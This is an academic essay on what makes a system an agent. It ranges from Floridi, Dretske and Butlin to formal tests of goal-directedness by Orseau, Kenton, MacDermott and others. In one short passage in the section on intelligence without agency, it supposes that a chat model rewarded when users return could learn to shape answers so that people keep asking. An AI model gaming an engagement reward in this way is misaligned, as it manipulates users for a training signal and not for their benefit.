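In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders wanted a notion of agency that could cover software, and they required neither a mind nor self-maintenance. Wissuchek and Zschech summarise their three conditions in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). An agent must be interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it functions without direct outside control) and adaptable (it learns from past interactions and changes how it behaves).

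A calculator is interactive but acts only when someone presses a key. A simple thermostat runs unattended but never learns from its mistakes. A Go program qualifies as an agent while it is learning from its games, but seems to lose its agency when engineers freeze its settings and release it. Floridi and Sanders accepted that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level at which someone describes it. The Go program appears to follow a fixed rule during a single match, but to adapt over months of training.

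Wissuchek and Zschech point out that these conditions do not require goals. A program whose behaviour changed for no purpose could therefore count as an agent. They add a fourth condition, that goals guide the behaviour, and judge that systems built on large language models come closest to meeting all four.

### What a learner's states mean to it

Dretske argued that what a calculator's states stand for makes no difference to it, so he had to explain how an animal could be different. His answer was that the animal learns. He developed this idea from the 1980s onwards and applied it to agency in *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999). Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) uses the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets to explain it.

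1. When red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system enters a particular state.
2. The bird tries pecking at the pellets, finds that they taste good and learns to peck whenever it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets. If the state had gone with gravel, pecking would not have paid off.

What the state indicates therefore helps to explain why the bird now pecks. The bending of a thermostat's strip indicates the temperature, and this also helps to explain why the strip controls the boiler, but only because an engineer knew how the strip behaves and connected it for that reason. Dretske grouped plants with thermostats. The flowers of the scarlet gilia change colour at the height of summer, so something in the plant must track the season, but evolution, rather than learning by the individual plant, connected it to the colour change.

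Dennett asked why learning should make a difference when evolution and design do not. The reply that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents is weak, because the two sides disagree about whether they are. Butlin's suggestion that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into making it is more promising, but it has a strange consequence, which Butlin accepts. If lightning in a swamp happened to assemble an exact copy of a living person, the copy would walk and talk as she does but would not yet be an agent, because it would have learned nothing.

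Butlin also argues that learning is not enough for agency. AlexNet, a program from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some internal pattern came to trigger the label "panda" because it occurred with pictures of pandas, so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. Yet it does not seem to pursue anything. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and in training it received the right label each time.

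Butlin therefore requires a system to learn from what its outputs lead to. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, can do this. One common method keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

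R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ (gamma) is a number that discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and the program moves each estimate halfway towards correcting its error, then a final move that earns a reward of 10 has an error of 10, and its estimate rises to 5. The next time the program plays the move before it, that move earns nothing but leads to a situation now worth 5. Its error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. Over many games, credit passes back to earlier moves, and the program comes to choose them for the sake of later rewards.

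On Butlin's account, a Go program that learned in this general way is an agent. It remains one after its engineers stop it learning, because its past learning still explains its moves. A second program that learned only to imitate the first would not be an agent, even if it always played the same moves. Anyone who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now will find this hard to accept. Butlin argues that the two programs play a good move for different reasons. The first plays it because such moves led to wins, and the second because the move was in the examples it copied.

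Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict the next word of existing text are not agents, because their outputs during training don't affect what they see next. But developers now also use reinforcement learning on whole tasks, in which an early search or a line of code changes what the model has to deal with later. A model trained this way meets Butlin's condition when it runs in a loop.

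The table applies the four accounts to the five test cases. The first column assumes that functional roles are enough for intentions, and the last uses Butlin's version of Dretske's view.

| | Intentions | Norms of its own | Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | Learned from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | No | No | No | No |
| Calculator | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Only on a very literal reading | No | No | No |
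| Go program that learned by self-play | Yes | No | While it is learning | Yes |
| Language model in a loop | Disputed | No | Arguably | Depends on its training |

### Intelligence without agency

A calculator is not an agent on any of the four accounts. Chollet would also deny that it is intelligent, and Dretske would deny that it even adds, so it is a less simple case of intelligence without agency than it looks.

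A better example would be a program that reads a medical question, gives an excellent answer and then resets. It might beat most doctors on any measure of performance. But it learned only from pairs of questions and answers, so it learned nothing about the effects of its answers, and it doesn't track whether the patient recovers.

Someone could object that answering is an action, with the correct answer as its goal. An answer also takes many words, so the program may have to choose early words to suit later ones. Butlin considered a similar case, translation programs that compare several possible sentences before committing to one. He concluded that this is not agency because the finished sentence is a single output, and the program does not choose it for its effect on later inputs. This seems right for a program that resets after every answer, but it is less clear for one that holds long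 conversations, especially if its developers reward it when people come back. Such a program could learn to give answers that make the next question more likely.

### Agency without intelligence

In the late 1950s, the biologist David Rogers filmed a white blood cell crawling among red blood cells after a single bacterium. The cell follows the zigzagging bacterium until it catches and engulfs it. Almost everyone who watches the film sees a chase. The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) opens with this film and notes that biology still has no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises.

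The bacterium is the more useful of the two examples because it lives independently, while a white blood cell is part of a body. Butlin points out that a heart can do its job well or badly without being an agent, and the same may be true of a white blood cell. The bacterium also has a very limited grasp of its situation. Barandiaran and colleagues note that *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, has no access to its own movements through space. It detects only a chemical signal that gets stronger or weaker as it changes how its flagella turn.

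One objection to this example is that bacteria have a little intelligence, as some scientists say. Lee's *What is cognitive about plant cognition* describes a dispute between researchers who find "minimal cognition" in bacteria, slime moulds and plants and others who think this misuses the word. The first group has a case on McCarthy's definition, because *E. coli* has to compare the signal's present strength with its strength a moment earlier, which is a simple computation.

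Others deny that a bacterium is an agent. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, ask whether the agency of organisms without a nervous system is real or only a useful fiction. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that an agent's actions must reflect what it has learned as an individual, whereas a single-celled organism seems to react the way its species always does. Dretske would presumably agree, since natural selection shaped the bacterium's responses much as it shaped the scarlet gilia's. The safest conclusion is that if a bacterium is an agent, it needs very little intelligence to be one.

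Floridi has applied the same idea to technology. List reports that he suggested in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that current AI is a new form of agency without any human-like intelligence. These systems get things done in the world and, in his view, do not need to understand anything to do so.

List contrasts Floridi's view that AI systems have agency without intelligence with that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote that people will one day recognise the leading language models of the time as the first examples of artificial general intelligence. The best systems also now score very highly on measures of intelligence based on performance or learning, which counts against Floridi. He can reply that he means human intelligence, which involves understanding, but then he is using a stricter sense of "intelligence" than of "agency". Someone who did the opposite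 could say that the same systems have intelligence without agency. A Go program has both if neither word requires a mind, and probably has neither if both words do.

### Agents that people use as tools

Aristotle called a slave a living tool. In the *Politics* he compared a ship's rudder, a lifeless instrument, with the lookout, a living one, and remarked that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would not need slaves. He defended slavery by claiming that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot deliberate for themselves. His own example of the lookout is evidence against this, because a lookout is useful only if he understands what to watch for and can judge when to shout. Treating him as a tool wrongs him, but he is still an agent.

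A guide dog is a less disturbing example. It takes its owner where she wants to go, but trainers teach it to refuse a command that would lead her into traffic. A dog that could not refuse would be a worse guide, so its agency is part of what makes it a good tool.

If an agent can be a tool, it matters who is responsible when it does harm. Many philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm but cannot be responsible for it, and no human had enough control to be responsible either. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that self-driving cars and military robots have supervised agency, meaning that they pursue goals by following rules, under the authority of someone who can stop them or take over. He concluded that the human and the machine act together, and that the human is responsible as the senior partner. He compared this to an adult who robs a bank with a child. The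 child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is to blame because he started the robbery and supervises it.

Köhler accepted that the machines have supervised agency but denied that they act together with their users. Two people who go for a walk together share an intention, unlike two strangers who happen to walk side by side. Köhler thought Michael Bratman's account of shared intention was the most favourable to Nyholm. It requires that each person intends that they act together, that their plans fit, and that both know all this. A passenger in a self-driving car only needs to intend to use the car to get home, and the car only needs to aim for the address. A chain of command does not help Nyholm's case, because people who act together under orders still need the shared intention.

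Köhler proposes instead that people use these machines as instruments, as they use horses to travel and dogs to find drugs. We already have rules for such cases. Someone who sells an attack dog must train it properly and warn the buyer of the risks, and the buyer must keep it away from bystanders. Köhler thinks makers and users of AI should meet stricter standards, because they have more control over what it does. If a dog and an unpredictable machine each have a 5% chance of injuring a bystander, he sees no difference in how much blame the user deserves.

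He gave a similar answer to the worry about unpredictability. Sending out an armed robot whose behavior nobody can predict is reckless, so whoever sends it is responsible. If a reliable machine causes harm after everyone has taken proper care, the harm is an accident, and there is no responsibility gap because nobody should be blamed.

Both philosophers hold the humans responsible, but Köhler's explanation is better because it does not require a car to share anyone's intentions. His treatment of accidents needs more care when a company makes many copies of the same machine. If each car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in a given year, an owner who maintains her car can reasonably call a death an accident. But a company with a million such cars on the road should expect about ten deaths a year, so it has to justify that number in advance.

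### Goals that come from outside

Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems are tools, not agents. He says that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of doing otherwise, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. In his view, people set an AI system's "intentions" from outside, developers put in any randomness in its behaviour, and its makers modify it when it fails to serve its purpose. He concludes that calling such a system an agent draws attention away from the organisations that are responsible.

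Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil make a related point by asking what is "up to" a system. It is up to a cat whether to scratch the couch, but not whether to shed hair. They claim that it is not up to a Mars rover whether to explore, or how. They are right about whether, since the rover cannot decide to stop exploring, but their claim about how is too strong. Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021, can plan its own route around rocks, because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive.

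The main reply is that where a goal came from does not settle whose goal it is now. People do not choose to feel hunger, and they get many of their values from their parents. Dennett raised the same problem about meaning with his example of a survival robot whose builder gave it the job of protecting him. List observes that a judge who holds someone responsible for breaking a contract does not ask whether that person controlled everything that formed her character. An employee can also make her employer's aim her own, so that it guides her even when nobody is watching.

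This reply defeats the argument from origin but does not show that any particular machine has goals of its own. That depends on what role the goal plays in the machine now. Butlin would ask whether learning from results has organised the machine's behaviour around the goal, even if engineers chose the rewards. A Go program passes that test. Barandiaran and colleagues would ask whether the machine has anything to lose, and a Go program has nothing to lose.

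Ohmura and colleagues distinguish four levels of agency. At the first, a system pursues a goal; at the second, it switches between goals; and at the third, it generates new ones. At the fourth, the agent itself determines what it does, which is what philosophers usually mean by agency when they discuss morality and free will. A system can reach the first two levels even if its goals come from outside. Rehak's argument has more force at the third, because a system that could never form or revise a goal would depend on its makers for every purpose it had. But a language model running in a loop sets itself many smaller goals during a task, such as finding out why a test failed, that nobody gave it individually.

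Rehak's other conditions are separate from the question of origin. Gurnee and Tegmark found places and dates encoded in language models, which counts against his claim that such systems have no internal representations. As for the possibility of doing otherwise, List argues that a system can have only one possible future when we describe every detail of its circuits, but several when we describe it as choosing between options. He thinks the same is true of people and their brain cells. Philosophers who reject this for people will reject it for machines too. These arguments don't answer Rehak's practical worry, but Köhler's view already does, because it holds that people remain responsible for the agents they use.

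If some machines are agents, they might also have moral standing, meaning that they would matter morally for their own sake. List holds that agency does not require consciousness, so a system could have goals and make choices without experiencing anything. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued that such a being could still have moral standing, because others could mistreat it by frustrating its aims for no reason. Peter Singer holds that a being that cannot suffer or enjoy anything has no interests, so blocking an unconscious machine's goal is bad only if it is bad for some conscious being. Defenders of Kagan's view have to explain how rich a being's goals must be, because if a bacterium's were enough, it would be wrong to wash our hands without a good reason. Defenders of Singer's have to explain why only feelings can make a life go better or worse, when many people want their projects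 to succeed even if they will never find out whether they did.

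## Tests for telling an agent from a device

If agency affects who is responsible for what a machine does, a test for it that does not rely on intuition would be useful. Since 2018, several groups have proposed calculations and experiments for this purpose. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. It contrasts an agent with a device, which is a system best described by a rule from inputs to outputs, without mention of goals. The paper proposes predicting a system's behavior using both kinds of description and seeing which predicts better.

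### Two competing predictions

Somebody first has to decide what the system's inputs and outputs are. The method then has four steps.

1. Record what the system receives and what it does at each moment.
2. Calculate how probable those actions would be if the system were a device. Nobody knows which rule it follows, so the calculation takes a weighted average over many rules, known as a mixture.
3. Calculate how probable the actions would be if the system were an agent, using a mixture of goals. For each goal, the assumption is that the system takes one of the best available actions most of the time and makes occasional mistakes.
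4. Combine the two probabilities with Bayes' rule, starting from even odds.

With even odds, Bayes' rule comes down to a simple fraction:

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the actions under the mixture of goals, and D is their probability under the mixture of rules. If A is 0.03 and D is 0.01, the system is an agent with probability 0.75.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle can react only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons). That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion possible rules. As an agent, it has only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

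The table gives their results as negative log likelihoods. Each is the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to the whole path, with the sign reversed, so a lower number means a better prediction. Raising e to the difference between the two numbers gives the odds. For the path straight to a balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the odds are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
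|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. The odds that it is an agent are still much higher than for the direct path to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues explained that the blue balloon is hard to reach, and that this outweighs the detours as evidence. A system without a goal would be unlikely to get there at all.

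The random path shows a weakness in the method. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 138.63, which is better than either mixture. Neither description predicts the path well, but the method has to divide all the probability between them, and it gives 92% to the device. A high probability of being a device can therefore simply mean that the goals on the list did slightly worse.

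The result also depends on the kinds of agent on the list. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device mixture scored 64.49 on this path and a mixture of agents with one fixed goal scored 92.14, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.30 and the triangle looked overwhelmingly like an agent.

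### A thermostat, a calculator and AlphaGo

Outside the maze, Orseau and colleagues informally discussed a few familiar cases. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. They considered a thermostat borderline because the rule "if the temperature is below the target, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the target" are about equally simple and lead to the same predictions.

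A calculator seems to be a device, because attributing a goal to it doesn't make its display easier to predict. Someone who assumes its goal is to show the right answer still has to do the arithmetic to know what it will show.

Orseau and colleagues' most interesting case is AlphaGo's policy network, the part of DeepMind's Go program that proposes a move directly from the position. The network is entirely reactive, turning a position into a move by a fixed calculation, yet it plays well even without the search that the full program uses to look ahead. Writing out that calculation would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description. They concluded that there can be strong reason to take the intentional stance toward a system that does no planning.

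These comparisons depend on how we measure simplicity. Orseau and colleagues considered giving every possible rule a weight that halves with each extra bit of its description, as Legg and Hutter did with environments. But one possible rule is "use this general planning program to pursue this goal", so any agent is also a device, whose description is longer only by the length of the planning program. If that program took 20 bits, the odds in favor of an agent could never exceed about a million to 1, however long anyone watched. Real planning programs are far longer, so the limit would be much higher.

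Orseau and colleagues could avoid this by also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. But the calculation doesn't penalise agents for planning, so if it penalised devices for planning, almost everything might look like an agent. They suggested compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. That may work well in practice, but nothing about a thermostat or a Go program determines how large the correction should be. They accepted that the result is a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

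### A goal for every fixed rule

The choice of goals matters a great deal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is uniquely optimal for some goal in some environment. A deterministic policy always does the same thing after the same history, and a uniquely optimal policy has a higher chance of achieving the goal than any other policy.

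A broken thermostat with its switch stuck on heats the room whatever the temperature, but there is a goal that fits it perfectly. The goal is to get at least one success signal from an environment that sends one with probability 3/4 at every step. If the device ever does anything except heat, the environment changes permanently into one where success is impossible.

The stuck thermostat is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of having had no success falls toward zero and is (1/4)^10, or less than one in a million, after ten steps. A thermostat that switched off at the first step would have only one chance to succeed, with probability 3/4. One that switched off at the second step would have two chances and fail with probability 1/16. Any departure from constant heating leaves some risk of failure, so the stuck thermostat's policy is the only perfect one. The same construction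 works for a calculator, a working thermostat or any other deterministic device. Leike and Hutter used a similar trick to give any chosen policy a high intelligence score.

The other half of the theorem concerns systems that act at random. A policy that chooses by coin toss between heating and not heating is an average of other policies, so its chance of success is an average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so the random policy can never be the only best one.

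An exception arises when memory is limited. Suppose a driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look the same and she cannot remember whether she has passed any. If she always turns off, she leaves too early, and if she never does, she misses the exit. If she turns off with probability x each time, she succeeds with probability (1 − x) × x, which is highest when x is one half. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the single best policy for a driver with no memory, although it succeeds only a quarter of the time.

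McGregor and colleagues said their work casts doubt on whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues proposed. It does show that fitting some goal perfectly is not evidence of agency. But Orseau and colleagues asked whether a goal predicts better than a rule, after allowing for how complicated each is. The goal that fits the stuck thermostat includes "always heat", so it is no simpler than the rule and has no advantage over it. The theorem is a more serious problem for anyone who runs the test without first limiting the goals or giving simpler ones more weight.

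### How well a given goal predicts

One way to limit the goals is to name one in advance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better a chosen goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does.

In their example, a mouse smells whether some cheese is to its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The measure compares the mouse with a whole range of imaginary cheese-seekers, from hopeless to perfect. Each of them behaves as randomly as it can, given how often it finds the cheese, so the comparison assumes nothing else about how a cheese-seeker behaves. The best match is the one that also succeeds 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is:

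0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accepted this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, but they noted that anyone who disliked the result could give it a minus sign. Without the minus sign, a thermostat wired backwards would get the same score for goal-directedness towards comfort as a working one.

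The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the options for each. One on-off decision can add at most 0.69, while the opening move in Go, with 361 points to choose from, can add up to 5.89. A higher score is stronger evidence that the system's success is not accidental, but a Go program would outscore a thermostat partly because Go offers more choices.

Unlike the test by Orseau and colleagues, the measure also does not compare a goal with a rule. A goal predicts a working thermostat's behavior much better than random guessing does, although a simple rule would predict it just as well. So the measure is better suited to gauging how strongly a system pursues a goal than to telling agents from devices. MacDermott and colleagues extended it to unknown goals by searching a set of candidates for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. If the set includes goals such as "do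 exactly what this device does", every deterministic device gets the top score.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argued that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and in a maze with one piece of cheese, all three goals lead to the same path. Another reason is that many goals involve other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The rival may be reasoning about the other mouse in the same way, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

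Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The difficulty of the calculation is weak support for this, because a real quantity can be hard to compute. They themselves noted that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent. Their point about specific goals is stronger, but an experimenter could answer part of it by swapping the cheese for bread and watching what the mouse does.

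They also described a remedy, proposed by Tom Everitt and colleagues, for the problem that a system may pursue a goal incompetently. The tester first measures what the system can do, and then how much of that ability it uses on the task. A clumsy mouse that tries hard would score higher than a skilful one that hardly tries.

### Changing what actions lead to

An experimenter can intervene instead of only watching, for example by swapping the cheese for bread. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such interventions to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. For example, a company that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

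They contrasted this with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Nothing could stop the water better, but the rock would not grow to fit a wider pipe. They thought Orseau and colleagues' method might wrongly count the rock as an agent, because the method is based only on what a system actually does. They added that the method cannot work when a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, because the description of its behaviour is already so short that a goal could not shorten it.

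The rock is a weak counterexample, because "stay where you are" is about as simple as a rule can be, and the goal of blocking the pipe would not predict the rock's behaviour any better. The objection would be more serious for something with complicated behaviour that suited a simple goal by chance, such as a random table of Go moves that all happened to be good. Its play would suggest that it wanted to win, and only a change in the rules would reveal that its moves did not depend on what winning required.

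Kenton and colleagues also illustrated their test with a mouse. It starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The chances of finding it are:

Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

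Going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Now the experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The two values swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start going left, provided it can find out about the change, for example by repeating the task many times. A clockwork mouse that always goes right does as well as a real one before the change, but afterwards it finds the cheese only 30% of the time.

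The ice gives a second test. If p falls to 0.25 while q stays at 0.9, the mouse usually slides the wrong way, so it should aim left to end up on the right. If both p and q change, aiming right is best again. A mouse that chooses correctly in all these cases must be responding to where its choices lead, because no fixed direction works in every case.

Similar experiments can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure that uses the results of many experiments to identify which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals behind them. They proved that the procedure is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally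 and that the experimenter can make every change the procedure needs.

One of their assumptions rules out some ordinary cases of teamwork. When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It would also treat a shepherd and a sheepdog as one agent if both wanted only to get the sheep into the pen.

### The thermostat and its designers

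To apply the test to a thermostat, Kenton and colleagues imagined changing the heater so that it cools the room. A simple thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process passes the test.

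Kenton and colleagues said much the same about reinforcement learning. Once developers freeze a program's learned policy, the program generally will not respond to a change in what its actions do. Retraining the program in the changed environment would produce a different policy. So the training process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy generally does not. The researchers considered this insight important because it shows that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

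If the test credits a thermostat with its designers' work, scissors pass too, because people who need to cut sheet metal have designed tin snips with longer handles and tougher blades. Almost any well-made tool would pass such a test, so the result reveals little about the tool. This fits Gregory's view that tools store solutions somebody else worked out.

Engineers who train a Go program don't have to work out a new solution themselves. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, they could change the scoring and run the same learning program again. The program would find a suitable strategy even if none of the engineers knew anything about Go. In this case an artefact does the adapting, whereas a team of people does it when designing a thermostat.

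The test also gives a different answer about AlphaGo's policy network than Orseau and colleagues do. Under the new rules, the frozen network would keep playing to surround as much territory as possible, and would lose. It is a good candidate for an agent if the criterion is how best to predict its moves under the usual rules, but it fails if an agent must adapt when the consequences change. A program that also searches might do better, because it could try out moves under the new rules if somebody gave it those rules.

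Kenton and colleagues said only that frozen policies fail "in general", and some should pass. A frozen policy may include fixed instructions for learning from recent events. If a language model in a loop reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may well stop using that command, although nobody has altered the model. Kenton and colleagues noted that people are easy to test partly because an experimenter can tell them what has changed, and the same is now true of these systems.

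The test with the altered heater is not very hard to pass, however. A thermostat with a few extra lines of code could check whether the room gets warmer after the heater comes on, and reverse the switch if it does not. Hardly anyone would think the extra code had made it an agent in any rich sense. The thermostat would still fail most similar tests, such as one in which opening the window became the only way to warm the room. The range of changes a system can cope with may be more informative than whether it passes any one test.

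### Agency and reference frames

Whether the thermostat passes thus depends on whether the test includes its designers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argued in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They divided Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four and argued that applying each one requires a prior choice. They called the four choices together a reference frame.

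An agent has to be distinct from its surroundings, but there are often several sensible places to draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on how she is using it. The boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network and the random number generator it uses, or only the network's last few layers. Some of the program's properties, such as which policy is best for it, can change with the boundary.

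**The source of action.** One test is whether a thing is the source of its own action, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can identify sources of action, but they acknowledged that its answer depends on which variables the investigator includes. If their icy-floor experiment left out the cheese, the mouse's position would look like its goal. They also analysed a learning program with one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how good they are. The procedure finds two agents in a detailed description of the program and one in a coarser description.

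Testing for agency by looking for a goal requires a principle that separates meaningful goals from silly ones, and people might choose different principles. Abel and colleagues observed that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of doing so. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If every outcome is worth zero, everything any system does is optimal.

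**Adaptation.** A machine that turns left when it sees a red light and right when it sees a green one adapts in the sense that its behaviour depends on what it sees, but not in the sense of changing the rule it follows. Anyone who uses adaptation as a test therefore has to decide which kinds of change count.

Abel and colleagues concluded that agency always depends on a reference frame, much as an object's speed depends on what we measure it against. They offered a philosophical argument and left a formal definition and proof to later work. They called the choice of frame "arbitrary" but said it is not yet clear which principles for choosing one are defensible.

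### Arbitrary or only relational?

Brett Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) objected in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. If they are right, then on a frame-dependent account, whether a thermostat is an agent would depend on the observer, much as whether it is attractive does.

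Many objective properties are relational. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs and, in ordinary amounts, harmless to people. Whether it is poisonous depends on who eats it, but not on anyone's opinion. Kenton and colleagues' test works the same way. Two investigators who agree on the boundary, the variables, the change they will make and the time they will allow for learning should get the same result from the same mouse. If one tests a thermostat and the other tests a thermostat together with its designers, their results will differ without conflicting, because they have tested different systems.

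Agency would be arbitrary only if there were also no good reason to prefer one frame to another. Abel and colleagues show only that several frames are often plausible. Kenton and colleagues suggest choosing variables that investigators can measure and change, and that matter either because an agent could influence them or because they are valuable in themselves. The investigator's purpose narrows the choice further. To predict what a thermostat will do tonight if the heater fails, an investigator should leave out the designers, who won't be there to help. But a company deciding whether to keep selling thermostats after such a failure should include them, since they can change the next model.

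The four choices are also less alike than the phrase "reference frame" suggests. Drawing a boundary settles which thing we are talking about. Deciding whether a fixed response to a red light counts as adapting settles what we mean by "adapting", much as people decide how tall someone must be to count as tall. Both choices matter, but having to make them does not make agency mysterious.

Goals are the hardest case. McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic device has some goal that fits it perfectly, so a verdict about agency depends mostly on the principle used to exclude silly goals. The obvious candidates are simplicity and usefulness, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the goal, and usefulness depends on who is making the prediction and what else they know. The comparison with speed is also imperfect here, because physicists have formulas for converting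 speeds between frames, but nobody has one for converting between verdicts about agency.

Agency seems to be relational, and classifying borderline cases is somewhat arbitrary. On any sensible choice of boundary and goals, a pair of scissors by itself will not change what it does when cutting stops being useful, whereas a hungry mouse will look elsewhere when the cheese moves. Reasonable choices give different answers for a simple thermostat, which may be why philosophers have argued about it for so long.

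### Looking inside the system

Kagan and colleagues hoped to avoid relying on observers' choices by classifying systems by how they process information. A Class I system has no memory, and its output follows directly from its input. A Class II system can have a memory and may lose information as it transforms its input, but it always follows the same rule. A Class III system changes its rule through its own activity. They proposed that only Class III systems can be agents, though some of them may not be.

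This condition excludes anything with completely fixed rules, so the red-light machine and the stuck thermostat both fail. Like the other tests, it has trouble with ordinary thermostats. Kagan and colleagues listed classical on-off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, although both terms describe a device that switches fully on or fully off. Class II seems right by their definitions, because nobody can work out a room's exact temperature just from knowing that the heater is on. The thermostat fails their condition either way, but the double listing suggests that the classification depends on how someone describes the system. The line between Class II and Class III also depends on the description, because a rule that changes can usually be rewritten as a more complicated fixed rule with a memory.

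Other researchers have looked for beliefs and goals inside a system. McGregor and colleagues describe how Virgo, Biehl and others tried to interpret each internal state as a set of beliefs about something the system can only partly observe. The interpretation is acceptable only if the beliefs change according to Bayes' rule whenever the system receives new information. This rules out many fanciful interpretations that would fit the system's behaviour at a single moment, but McGregor and colleagues say that there are generally still many ways to interpret the same system as an agent.

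In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to detect goal-directedness in the internal activity of a neural network. They trained copies of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every word or word fragment in an answer, and others on only one, chosen at random. Xu and Rivera then trained a second program to identify which type of feedback a copy had received from its internal activity. The program could still do this when the copies had been trained on a different set of problems.

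Xu and Rivera reasoned that sparse feedback resembles having rewards in only a few situations, which forces a system to plan further ahead. That makes sense for a mouse that must cross a maze to find cheese. It is less convincing for a language model that receives feedback on one random fragment, because the model does not have to plan a route to that fragment. The experiment shows that sparse and dense training leave different traces inside a model, but they had to assume that the difference relates to goals.

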